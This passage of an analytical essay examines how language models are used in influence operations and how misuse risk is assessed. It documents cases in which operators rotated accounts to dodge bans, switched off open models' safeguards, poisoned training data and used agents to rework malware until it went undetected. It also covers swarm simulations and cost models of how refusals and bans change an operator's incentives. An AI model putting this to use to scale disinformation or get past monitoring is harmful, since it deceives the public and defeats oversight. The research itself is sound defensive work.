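where $p_i$ is the share of the article that belongs to topic $i$. An article about only one topic scores zero, and one spread evenly over all 28 gets the highest score. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is less direct evidence of a broader site than it sounds, because a site could cover 28 subjects in 28 separate articles and still average zero. A separate measure found much more about guns and crime after the change, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. However, the site had changed its sources at the same time, so the model may not have been responsible for the new subjects.

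In a survey experiment, people read articles from before or after the site began using GPT-3, then rated how much they agreed with the argument and how credible the site was. The ratings did not differ significantly, according to PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*. The survey could have missed a small difference in persuasiveness. But human writers at partisan outlets wrote the earlier articles, and GPT-3, which is now very old, produced far more text without an obvious loss of quality.

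Wack and colleagues could not rule out other changes inside the operation at around the same time, such as more staff or money. They also think most of the rewritten articles were meant to make DCWeekly look like a real news outlet. The site's more important purpose was to help spread over a dozen invented stories, mainly about Ukrainian corruption. One was that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. The model greatly increased the amount of background material, but the study doesn't show that the model made the invented stories spread further.

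### One operator in place of a staff

During the 2016 American election, the Internet Research Agency had about 400 people producing blogs, memes, comments and fake personas. At its height the operation published almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

In the Bangladeshi case, one person in a rural district ran an operation supporting the Awami League, which has been out of power since 2024. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and wrote a program, "fake_news_3.py", that requested 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. Other software turned the text into audio and video and scheduled the uploads to YouTube. The model supplied the supposed facts as well as the wording, while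 the operator chose the targets and a tone simple enough for "even village people" to understand.

Influence operations also used models for work that had little to do with writing news. Three accounts linked to Iranian state institutions used Claude to produce manuals, personas, lists of targets and a schedule for spreading content. Anthropic believes this work would otherwise have required a fully staffed office. In Malaysia, a Turkish technology company offered paying customers access to a system built with Claude that managed about a thousand fake accounts and profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies.

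These comparisons with a human staff are estimates, because nobody measured how many people the same work would have taken. They are plausible for writing, translating and programming, but less convincing for influence as a whole. The Internet Research Agency's material reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, while the Bangladeshi operator had no known wider audience. The Russians in Latin America still employed local researchers, and campaigns that run entirely without people are still only a prediction.

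Using a commercial model also exposes an operation to the company that runs the model. The Russians asked ChatGPT to write up their work for their superiors, and so described much of it to OpenAI. Linvill told NPR that this attempt to save effort had helped get them caught.

### What the companies can't see

Each company sees only what people do with its own models. The Central African operation used Claude and the Latin American one used ChatGPT, but investigators have linked both to Politology, an organisation that grew out of Wagner's influence work. So Anthropic and OpenAI may each have seen a different part of the same organisation's activity. Neither can see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers, and OpenAI reports that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese models of this kind.

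Other operations have come to light through leaks and outside investigations. Leaked documents suggest that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, has used generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). In the United States, Tyler Johnston of the nonprofit The Midas Project investigated a news site that had published 94 articles through an automated system and sent bots under false names to interview real people. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* reports that a detection tool classified 69 per cent of the articles as entirely machine-generated. Such tools often make mistakes, so the exact figure is doubtful.

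Even on their own services, companies can't catch everything. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that may be innocent or part of an operation. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found. The published reports therefore probably make the average misuser look more sophisticated than they are, and we can't learn from them how many successful operations have gone unnoticed.

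Low reach is also hard to interpret when a company interrupts an operation. Anthropic reports that it stopped the network of 70 news sites before the sites could build a real audience. But by then they had been publishing for more than two months, with hundreds of fake accounts promoting them, so the early intervention probably isn't the only reason their audience was small.

Researchers outside the AI companies have found low engagement too. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report by the network-analysis company Graphika, found that AI had increased the speed and scale of influence campaigns, but that the quality was often poor and engagement minimal. *More sophistication, less slop*, by the contractor Two Six Technologies, found that the typical fake Russian or Chinese account got one response, such as a like or share, for every three to 50 posts. Each year about 15 pro-Russian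 accounts did much better, with tens of thousands of followers, but even they averaged only 17 to 22 responses per post, some from other fake accounts. In an October 2025 talk summarised in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro reported little evidence that such campaigns have major effects or that language models were amplifying propaganda.

That talk came before the operations of 2026, several of which reached real media. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, October 2026) concludes that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains an open question. DCWeekly supports the conclusion about quantity, and the Iranian articles support the one about quality, since editors accepted them. The documented cases offer almost no evidence about public opinion, because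 investigators counted views, followers and press reports, and had no control group of people who had not seen the material.

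## Does the danger of misuse depend on what the model comprehends?

It can be reassuring to hear that a language model doesn't understand what it writes. The argument that this should not reassure anyone about misuse has three premises:

1. Disinformation does harm through what people read, believe and do.
2. Its effect on them depends on the text, its apparent source and its spread, not on whether the writer comprehended it.
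3. In misuse, a person supplies the aim and picks out the output worth using.

The third premise matters because a writer that doesn't understand what its words will do might produce aimless text or fail to recognize its good drafts. The campaign worker who wants a false report about a polling station supplies the purpose and chooses the drafts. If all three premises are true, a model's lack of comprehension doesn't make it any safer in that worker's hands. The premises are roughly true of the polling-station report, but each has exceptions.

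### Does all the harm go through readers?

An influence operation does little harm if nobody reads its posts, whoever wrote them. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) cite research on the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, which found that one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content and found no effect on opinions or turnout. They don't regard the operation as a complete failure, because it also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust. Some operators may even welcome being exposed, since people who learn that fake accounts are common may start to doubt real ones. This harm depends on what people believe about others online, not on whether they believe the false story.

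Harassment, unlike disinformation, can work without anyone believing it. Thousands of abusive messages can drive a journalist out of public life even if every reader knows they are nonsense.

The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network publishes the same articles on hundreds of web domains, with awkward pages and few human visitors. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the network mainly targets the software that collects training text for language models. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy list the "poisoning" of language models among the long-term consequences of AI-assisted campaigns.

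Disinformation can reach people through a chatbot's answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, gave Claude a leading prompt about Ukrainians who die crossing the Tisza River to avoid conscription. Claude confirmed a false figure of 450 deaths a month and cited a Pravda site. In March 2026, Ukrainian officials had put the total number of deaths from all illegal border crossings since February 2022 at 70.

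A person still eventually reads the falsehood, so the first premise still holds. But Claude read it first, and its functional comprehension mattered, because a model that recognised the source as unreliable would not have passed the figure on. The argument about misuse concerns the model that writes disinformation, so it is no reason to ignore the comprehension of a model that reads it.

### Comprehension can still shape the text

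The second premise is easier to assess in a more exact form. Let $H$ be the harm, $t$ the text, $s$ its apparent source, $r$ its reach and $c$ the writer's comprehension. The premise is that

$$P(H \mid t, s, r, c) = P(H \mid t, s, r)$$

Once we know what the text says, who seems to have written it and who sees it, we learn nothing more about the harm from knowing what the writer understood. The false polling-station report, for example, keeps the same voters at home whoever wrote it.

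Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) illustrates how much the risk depends on things other than the text. Meta says it identified the influence networks in the report through the accounts' behaviour, technical traces and connections to one another. When it removes a fake account, the account's posts disappear too, however well written they are.

However, the equation holds the text fixed, and comprehension may affect which text the model writes. A model that couldn't follow its own story might close the polling station in one paragraph and send voters there in the next. If we leave out source and reach for simplicity, the overall risk is

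$$P(H \mid c) = \sum_t P(t \mid c)\,P(H \mid t)$$

and comprehension enters through $P(t \mid c)$, the chance that the model produces each text. Good disinformation may therefore require functional comprehension, in which case a model without it would be less dangerous.

The usual reply is that we can measure the text. Poor comprehension protects voters only if it makes the reports worse, in which case testers will find the mistakes. This works well for the reports testers have read, but they can read only a sample.

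That sample has to include texts in the languages a campaign would use. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Walulya (2026) considers how automated influence might work in Mali and Ethiopia, and suggests that gaps in African-language training data may limit such campaigns but also weaken defences against them. Someone who tested a model only in English could overestimate the danger in Amharic, and would not notice if a later model became much better in that language.

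Comprehension can also reduce risk, because a model that didn't recognise the polling-station request as harmful might write the report more readily.

### Who picks the output?

People who use a model can hide its failures by throwing them away. Lin gives the example of Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's DALL·E and chose about 20 for an exhibition. A propagandist can select false stories the same way. If one draft in five is usable, the propagandist reads five on average to find one, and the audience never sees the rejected drafts.

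A second model can do some of this work, as the reward model did when it chose among a small Llama model's replies. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) automated both the writing and the grading on ordinary hardware. Four small models wrote 11,520 replies to Reddit discussions in the voices of eight political characters, such as an aggressive, sarcastic member of the far right. The only rater was another copy of one of the four models, which scored how well each reply matched its character's style, tone and political stance on a scale from 1 to 5.

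The description of the character affected the results more than the choice of model. When the characters had to answer a counterargument, they kept more closely to their ideology and produced more extreme content. But the model that graded the replies had the same design as one of the models that wrote them, so it may have rated that model's replies more favourably. Olejnik also didn't measure whether the replies persuaded anyone. The experiment shows that models can write propaganda and sort it by a standard a person has chosen, but not that this standard identifies propaganda that persuades readers.

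### What if agents run the campaign?

An AI agent uses a model to plan and carry out actions, such as opening an account or posting a message, and adjusts to the results. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to responses in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. A swarm could test millions of small variations on a message and spread the ones that got the best response.

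It could also fake a consensus. Suppose a reader thinks that a neighbour is twice as likely to complain about Tarnbeck's water if it is contaminated. Ten independent complaints would multiply the odds of contamination by $2^{10}$, or about a thousand. If one operator's agents wrote all ten, they should leave the odds unchanged, but a reader who takes them for ten neighbours will be nearly certain, even if no single complaint is especially good.

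Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe "conditional claims", meaning that the harms may occur, depending partly on how platforms are designed and moderated. Walulya distinguishes swarms from two more familiar practices, in which people use AI to produce content or manage a set of fake characters centrally. Walulya found no clear evidence as of October 2026 that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale.

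Researchers have shown parts of the idea in simulations. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a small version of X with 50 agents. They instructed ten to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, while the other 40 played ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts. In one version, the ten agents knew only their goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met every five rounds to review their results and agree on a strategy.

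Just telling the operators who their teammates were made them coordinate almost as much as holding meetings did. They shared one another's posts and their messages became more alike, although nobody had told them how to coordinate. The researchers later got consistent results with 500 agents, according to USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026). *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) describes a simulation with up to 100,000 agents that records how a campaign changes the beliefs of a simulated population. These experiments show that software can run a campaign toward a goal the researchers chose, but real people may respond very differently from simulated ones.

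Evidence from real platforms is less clear. Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026), by researchers who build bot-detection tools, describes an earlier network of AI accounts on X that gained a significant following. The researchers' own detector could not distinguish these accounts from human ones. According to Candid.Technology's *Anthropic's Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas*, an "influence-as-a-service" business that ran more than 100 fake characters used Claude to write the accounts' content and to make decisions about their activity.

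In a *New York Times* investigation from September 2026, reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), American officials said that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used agents built on freely available Chinese models for every stage of influence campaigns. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts by themselves and filled them with false posts, though the report calls the campaigns crude. In most cases the operators had turned off the models' safeguards.

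Meta seems to have described the same Iranian campaign in more ordinary terms. It removed 35 accounts that posed as Americans or shared political memes, and about 79,400 people followed at least one of them on Instagram. Meta said human operators ran the accounts and AI made some of the content. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that the operators also asked politicians and news outlets to collaborate, and that every attempt failed.

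Partial automation is well documented, but the evidence that agents ran whole campaigns comes mainly from officials who spoke anonymously. Meta found that an Israeli operation for hire used AI to mass-produce comments that suited the posts they appeared under, which made its main accounts look popular. It had not yet seen hostile groups use more autonomous agents "extensively at scale". The officials may know things that Meta doesn't, or Meta may have left out details. Two Six Technologies reports that fake Russian and Chinese accounts halved their posting between 2024 and 2026, and that their operators were not widely using agents to create new accounts.

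Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview also suggested limits to the model's abilities. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the tests, the model still needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not effectively manage a network of fake characters alone. With its full safety training, it refused both test campaigns from the start. Anthropic has since released newer models, so these limits may be out of date.

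Agents could also take over decisions about whom to address and when. In *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Yayboke argues that these choices matter as much as the content and proposes that the United States use agents in its own operations abroad. The agents would find influential sources in a target country, monitor them for changes, and suggest a time and place for each message. People would check the sources and keep control at several points. The proposal is not evidence that anyone has done this, but it shows how a model's comprehension of an audience could affect a message's reach as well as its wording.

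If agents do more of a person's work, their functional comprehension matters more. In a campaign without supervision, no editor will remove a mistake like "Mayor Trump", and an agent that forgets which fake nurse said what could expose the whole network. Weak functional comprehension is therefore a little reassuring about such campaigns, at least until models improve. As with single texts, though, researchers can test what the agents accomplish.

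A model still doesn't seem to need to grasp the significance of what it writes. An agent that posts whatever gets the most shares only has to track the share count, not understand what the posts will do to anyone. The third premise needs a small correction. A person still chooses the aim, but another model can select what works, as can the audience through its clicks.

### Falsehoods that nobody asked for

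Sometimes a model produces a falsehood that nobody wanted and nobody checked. Lin mentions two legal cases. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline liable for misinformation from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. In *Mata v. Avianca*, AI had invented court decisions cited in the case. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) adds that chatbots occasionally link to websites that belong to foreign influence operations. Someone set up those websites to deceive people, but the chatbot's developer and its user presumably wanted accurate answers.

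The argument about misuse doesn't apply to an unsupervised chatbot's mistakes, because no person supplies a deceptive aim or discards the drafts that don't work, as a propagandist would. The mistakes go straight to users. If the chatbot answers a million questions and gets one in a thousand wrong, users receive a thousand wrong answers. Better functional comprehension would directly reduce that number, so a lack of comprehension is part of the danger from these falsehoods.

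### Which kinds of harm tolerate mistakes?

How much a model's reliability matters depends on what someone wants to do with it. The scam networks in Tech Edition's *Meta outlines evolving scam and influence threats in latest adversarial report* try many scripts, drop those that fail and reuse those that work in other countries. If each message has a probability $p$ of fooling someone, the chance that at least one of $n$ messages succeeds is

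$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With a success rate of one in a thousand, 5,000 messages have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one victim. By contrast, a technical procedure may work only if every step is right. If each of $k$ steps is correct with probability $q$, the chance of success is

$$q^k$$

A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 20-step procedure only about 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. These figures assume that one step doesn't affect the next, which is only roughly true, but they help show why the same model can be very useful for a kind of harm where some attempts can fail and nearly useless for one where every step must succeed.

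| Kind of output | What a mistake usually does | How much reliability matters |
|---|---|---|
| Mass abuse | Almost nothing, since the target still receives the rest | Very little |
| Mass scam messages | Loses one possible victim | Little |
| Mass disinformation | Makes some readers suspicious | Little, if the main claim is clear |
| A hoax aimed at a few people | May expose the whole attempt | Considerably |
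| Technical help that has to work | Makes the attempt fail | Greatly, unless the user can find and fix mistakes cheaply |

Errors can make disinformation fail. The Russian operators who posed as an education authority in Peru needed their emails to look official to the schools that received them. An operator who copies an activist's account to deceive the activist's friends has even less room for error.

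Mistakes can also matter less in technical work if the user has a quick test. Suppose a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, but a test catches every failure and the user can retry up to twice. The chance of getting a step right rises to 99.9 per cent, and the chance of completing all 20 steps to 98 per cent.

Anthropic describes something similar in a Russian espionage operation, where AI agents checked whether security products detected the operation's malicious software and reworked it until it went undetected. In Anthropic's cyber cases generally, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Where testing is slow, expensive or dangerous, a user can't correct a model this way and has to rely much more on the model getting things right.

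A model's failures at technical work can offer some reassurance about misuse that depends on such work. How much they offer depends on how often the model fails under realistic conditions, including with whatever tests and tools a user would have. If the procedures it produced worked, a theory that the model understands nothing would not make them any less dangerous.

### Relying on a model and misusing it

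The doctor with the unusual diagnosis needs one particular answer to be true, and her patient will suffer if it is wrong. A propagandist needs enough people to believe a text, which he can partly judge from shares and replies. If the text is false, its readers suffer most of the harm. A model that succeeds through a shortcut may therefore be a serious problem for the doctor but good enough for the propagandist.

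The difference is smaller when propagandists can't check the output. The people behind the fake Burke Institute missed the "Svetofor coalition" mistake, and DCWeekly's operators missed their model's notes. An operator who leaves a whole campaign to AI agents depends on them much more, and has some of the doctor's reasons to care whether they can handle unfamiliar situations.

Even this operator only needs a model with functional comprehension. The operator has no obvious use for one that also appreciates what the campaign will do to people, and may prefer to avoid such a model because it might refuse to help.

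### Two opposite mistakes

Some people say that a language model is only autocomplete, so it must be harmless. Others say that it is dangerous, so it must understand what it is doing. They disagree about the models but make the same assumption, that only something that understands can be dangerous. If $D$ means that a system is dangerous and $U$ that it understands, the assumption is

$$D \implies U, \quad \text{which is equivalent to} \quad \neg U \implies \neg D$$

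Some people conclude that language models pose no danger of misuse because the models don't understand what they write, while others take the danger as evidence that they do.

The danger of misuse doesn't depend on what the model comprehends, and we can see this without deciding what language models understand. Before DCWeekly's operators used a model, they spread propaganda by copying and pasting, which requires no understanding from the software.

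The word "autocomplete" also describes how developers train a model better than it describes the product people use. Lin recommends judging the whole deployed system, including its search tools and any software that lets it act and respond to the results. Such software can let a text predictor open accounts and read replies to its posts, which it can't do on its own.

Inferring understanding from danger causes other problems. Lin warns that treating models as something like persons draws attention away from practical choices, such as what they are trained on and which tools they can use, and toward premature questions about their rights. The inference could also lead an investigator to look for a model's motive when the operator's motive is in the prompt. A model may well understand the polling-station report, but the number of voters who stay at home is not evidence that it does.

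## What should a risk assessment measure?

Suppose an election official wants to know how many votes could be lost because of false reports about polling stations written by a new language model. A score for how well the model writes such reports gives only part of the answer. The official also needs to know who wants the reports, how often the model writes them when asked, how many voters read and believe them, and what the people who want the reports could have done without the model.

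### Splitting the risk into parts

For one kind of misuse, the expected harm is roughly

$$H = n \times c \times u \times r \times h$$

where $n$ is the number of requests from people who want to misuse the model, $c$ is the share of requests it complies with, $u$ is the share of the resulting texts that are usable, $r$ is the number of people who read each usable text, and $h$ is the average harm per reader.

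Suppose a campaign worker asks a model for 200 reports about closed polling stations (the numbers are invented). The model writes 60 per cent of them and half of those are usable, which leaves 60 reports. If 50 voters read each one and one reader in a hundred stays at home as a result, the reports prevent 30 votes. But in the same time the worker could have written 40 reports by hand, which would have prevented 20 votes. The model's uplift is therefore only the difference of 10 votes.

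Generation capability mostly affects $u$, and propensity affects $c$. Persuasion experiments give some idea of $h$, and the Breakout Scale is a rough guide to $r$. The number of requests depends mainly on people's aims, but a model can raise that number by making misuse easier. In its cyber cases, Anthropic found lone operators running campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

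The parts also affect one another. People can reword a request that the model refuses, so $c$ depends partly on how persistent they are. And $r$ may fall as the number of reports rises, because the fiftieth report about the same polling station will mostly reach people who have already seen one.

### Compared with what?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that assessments of open models, whose weights anyone can download, should concentrate on marginal risk. This is the amount by which the models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search. They propose six steps for assessing it:

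1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six may still have been right, but they did not by themselves show that open models made the harm more likely. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for non-consensual sexual images of real people, because users could adapt an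 open image model to a particular person and the defences were weak.

The result of a risk assessment depends on the baseline. Suppose each of five new models lets an operator produce 20 per cent more disinformation than the one before. Each increase is small, but together they multiply the operator's output by $1.2^5$, or about 2.5. An assessor who compared each model only with its predecessor could approve all five.

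The largest developers partly avoid this problem by using a fixed baseline to decide which capabilities are dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) suggests comparing a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares it with a world without generative AI. But a moving baseline can still affect their decisions about safeguards. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, in which case releasing its own model probably adds little risk. Even if each decision is reasonable, several companies following such rules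 could gradually increase the total risk.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm an open model will eventually do, partly because users can weaken its safeguards through further training.

### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic describes uplift as how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it, and looks at the actor's speed, scale and depth. It introduces these measures for hacking, and its cases suggest what each one covers. For speed, one group went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. For scale, an operator searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys. For depth, Russian spies spent several days working out the design of a drone's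 vision system from stolen software.

The same measures can apply to influence operations. Speed matters much more to someone who needs a false report to circulate before the polls close than to a site that publishes every day. DCWeekly's operation grew in scale, publishing more articles after it began using GPT-3. Depth might include adapting one story to the politics of several countries, as the network of 70 news sites did.

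Investigators can see what an operator did with Claude, but they usually have to guess what the operator would have done without AI. DCWeekly is a rare case in which researchers could compare an operation's work before and after it started using AI.

### What a usable post costs

The money an operator saves on writing is easier to estimate. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compares a person who writes social media posts with a person who reviews a model's drafts. A writer who earns $w$ an hour and produces $L$ posts an hour costs $w/L$ per post. Reviewing a draft is $\alpha$ times as fast as writing a post, generating the draft costs $IC$, and a share $p$ of the drafts is usable. Using the model is cheaper when

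$$\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + IC\right)\frac{1}{p} < \frac{w}{L}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a writer earns $20 an hour and writes 10 posts an hour, so each post costs $2. The same person can review 100 model-generated drafts an hour, so each draft costs $0.20 to review, plus $0.001 to generate. If half the drafts are usable, the operator needs an average of two per post, which cost about $0.40 in total.

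| Share of drafts that are usable | Drafts needed per usable post | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | $0.20 |
| 50% | 2 | $0.40 |
| 25% | 4 | $0.80 |
| 10% | 10 | $2.01 |
| 5% | 20 | $4.02 |

The advantage of using a language model disappears when only about one draft in ten is usable, because reviewing a draft is ten times as fast as writing one. Generating drafts costs so little that the break-even share is close to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the ratio of reviewing speed to writing speed.

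Nobody outside these operations knows the real values, so Musser ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing values from plausible ranges. Press reports about Russian operations suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and 5 to 25 posts an hour. Studies of programmers who use AI suggested that reviewing is 2 to 10 times as fast as writing. On average, a model became worth using when 25 per cent of its drafts were usable, with a 95 per cent interval from 12 to 51 per cent. The worked example is therefore at the favourable end for the propagandist. If 75 per cent of drafts were usable, an operator would save about $3 million on ten million posts, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

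In this calculation, the model's comprehension affects the cost only through $p$, the share of drafts that are usable. If the model loses track of a story or misjudges the audience, the reviewer has to throw away more drafts, and $p$ falls. Comprehension doesn't change the writer's wage, the writer's speed or the price of generating a draft, so an operator would pay the same for a model that comprehended nothing if as many of its drafts were usable.

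Once most drafts are usable, improving the model's comprehension saves little money. In the example, raising the usable share from 10 to 20 per cent saves a dollar per post, while raising it from 80 to 90 per cent saves less than three cents. Even GPT-3 may have been good enough to save money. Musser cites an experiment in which researchers used it to generate 18 propaganda articles and rejected only two as irrelevant to the intended claim, although relevance is a low standard.

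Reviewers can also raise the usable share by editing drafts. If the reviewer in the example did this and handled only 50 drafts an hour, each would cost about $0.40. If editing raised the usable share from 30 to 90 per cent, the cost per post would fall from $0.67 to $0.45. But if half the drafts were usable without editing, editing would cost more than it saved. A tester who counts only drafts that need no editing may therefore underestimate how useful a model is to someone willing to edit.

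### What refusals and bans add to the cost

A refusal counts as an unusable draft, so in the earlier formula $p = c \times u$, where $c$ is the share of requests the model fulfils and $u$ is the share of its drafts that are usable. If half of its drafts are usable, the model has to refuse about 80 per cent of requests before the worker in the example would do better to write by hand. The real figure would be higher, because skipping a refusal takes less time than reviewing a post. In Kowal and colleagues' tests, even GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused requests to argue for conspiracy theories far less often than that. A model's ability to recognise harm therefore slows this operator down only if it leads to refusals, and only a very high refusal rate cancels out the time saved by using the model.

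A company can also ban accounts that misuse its model, but the operator may be able to switch to an open one. If $\lambda$ is the chance that a draft leads to a ban, $P$ is the cost of each ban, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the usable shares for the company's model and the open model, the operator will prefer the company's model as long as

$$P\lambda < \left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + IC\right)\frac{p_1 - p_2}{p_2}$$

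Suppose each ban costs the operator an hour of work, or $20, and that 50 per cent of drafts from the company's model are usable, compared with 45 per cent from the open model. The operator will switch to the open model once more than about one draft in 900 leads to a ban. After switching, the operator pays about $0.45 for each usable post instead of $0.40, so even perfect monitoring by the company would add less than five cents a post. How much a company can reduce the risk therefore depends on which models other developers have released.

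Propagandists don't always choose the cheapest method. Musser suggests that government departments whose status depends on how many people they employ may not want to save labour. Other propagandists prefer whatever is easiest to use. By 2023, networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's standard refusal messages, which suggests that their operators weren't reviewing what they posted.

### Was writing ever the bottleneck?

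Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier objected in 2023 that the supply of false content never limited misinformation. If there is already more false content than people want to read, a model that produces more may make little difference, however well it writes.

Kapoor and colleagues criticise Musser's study on similar grounds. It showed that models make content cheaper, but did not examine demand for the content or whether it works on real people. It also left out the costs of distribution, such as maintaining fake accounts and avoiding moderation, which they think are probably larger than the cost of writing. Musser largely agrees about distribution, and says that maintaining a network of accounts often costs more than producing its content.

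If distributing each post in the worked example costs $6, using a model cuts the operator's total cost per post from $8.00 to $6.40, a saving of 20 per cent instead of 80. Even if the content were free, the saving would be only 25 per cent.

Limited demand could reduce the uplift to zero. The example of the 60 false reports assumed that each reached 50 new voters. If all 60 went to one Facebook group whose members had already seen the first 40, the 20 extra reports that the model made possible would reach nobody new.

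This objection is a serious problem for anyone who treats a generation score as a measure of risk. But it doesn't support measuring comprehension instead. Comprehension would affect most of these outcomes by improving the content, and the objection is that content is not the limiting factor.

One reply is that better content can make distribution cheaper. Musser points out that copied posts and awkward translations have often helped investigators identify fake accounts, and that language models are unlikely to produce either. The Iranian operators who used ChatGPT to improve their articles reached readers because editors accepted the articles. If a model also reduced the cost of distribution in the example from $6 to $4, the total cost would fall by 45 per cent.

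The objection is also weaker for conversations than for posts. False articles were plentiful before language models, but few people had time to argue with thousands of strangers individually. A model can do that, and conversations persuade people more than static messages do. But someone still has to get those strangers to talk to the model. Velez and colleagues' assistant had almost no effect when it waited for a suitable subject to come up.

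A language model probably gives little uplift to a campaign worker who needs only one false report aimed at one neighbourhood, because most people could write it themselves. It gives real uplift if the worker doesn't write the local language well or needs the report within minutes.

### What OpenAI and Google test

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, then dropped it in April 2025. It now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. To be tracked, a capability must create a plausible, measurable and new risk of severe harm, and the effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

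OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria. A false report that swung an election would not by itself kill thousands of people, so a model could be extremely good at writing such reports and still fall outside the framework. The decision therefore doesn't mean that the models are unpersuasive. OpenAI says many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, and that it deals with its own part by prohibiting political manipulation and investigating misuse.

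The revision divided safety experts, according to Fortune (2025). *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, agrees that society has to respond to persuasion but argues that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from tracking it. The post also notes that a model reached the old framework's top threshold only if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests.

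For the capabilities it does track, OpenAI tests what a determined misuser could get out of a model, using a version that almost never refuses and the best available tools and settings. This separates capability from propensity, and comprehension is not a criterion. The framework does mention understanding among possible safeguards against a model causing harm by itself. A developer might argue that the model is safe because it consistently understands and follows instructions. In that argument comprehension is a reason for reassurance, whereas people who call models "just autocomplete" are reassured by its absence.

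OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version since. In August 2026, after an OpenAI model showed signs of dangerous hacking ability, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* promised to develop the framework further, but for reasons to do with monitoring, alignment and security. In September, its *Path to Astra* applied the existing framework to that model and gave it the highest rating for cybersecurity risk.

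Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a category for "harmful manipulation". It told Axios that its new evaluations included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The April 2026 revision keeps the category but calls it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions with it, and if this can reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

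This definition seems to cover a chatbot that manipulates the people who talk to it, but not a model that writes articles for a fake news site, because the site's readers never interact with the model. The 2026 revision also added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that act against their developers' wishes, but not manipulation.

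In Google DeepMind's (2026) manipulation tests, researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a comparison without AI or to a model with explicit or non-explicit steering. Afterwards they measure attitudes again, along with behaviour. They record efficacy, which is how well the manipulation works, and propensity. This design measures effects on people, which a test that only scores texts cannot do, and the comparison group lets researchers estimate uplift.

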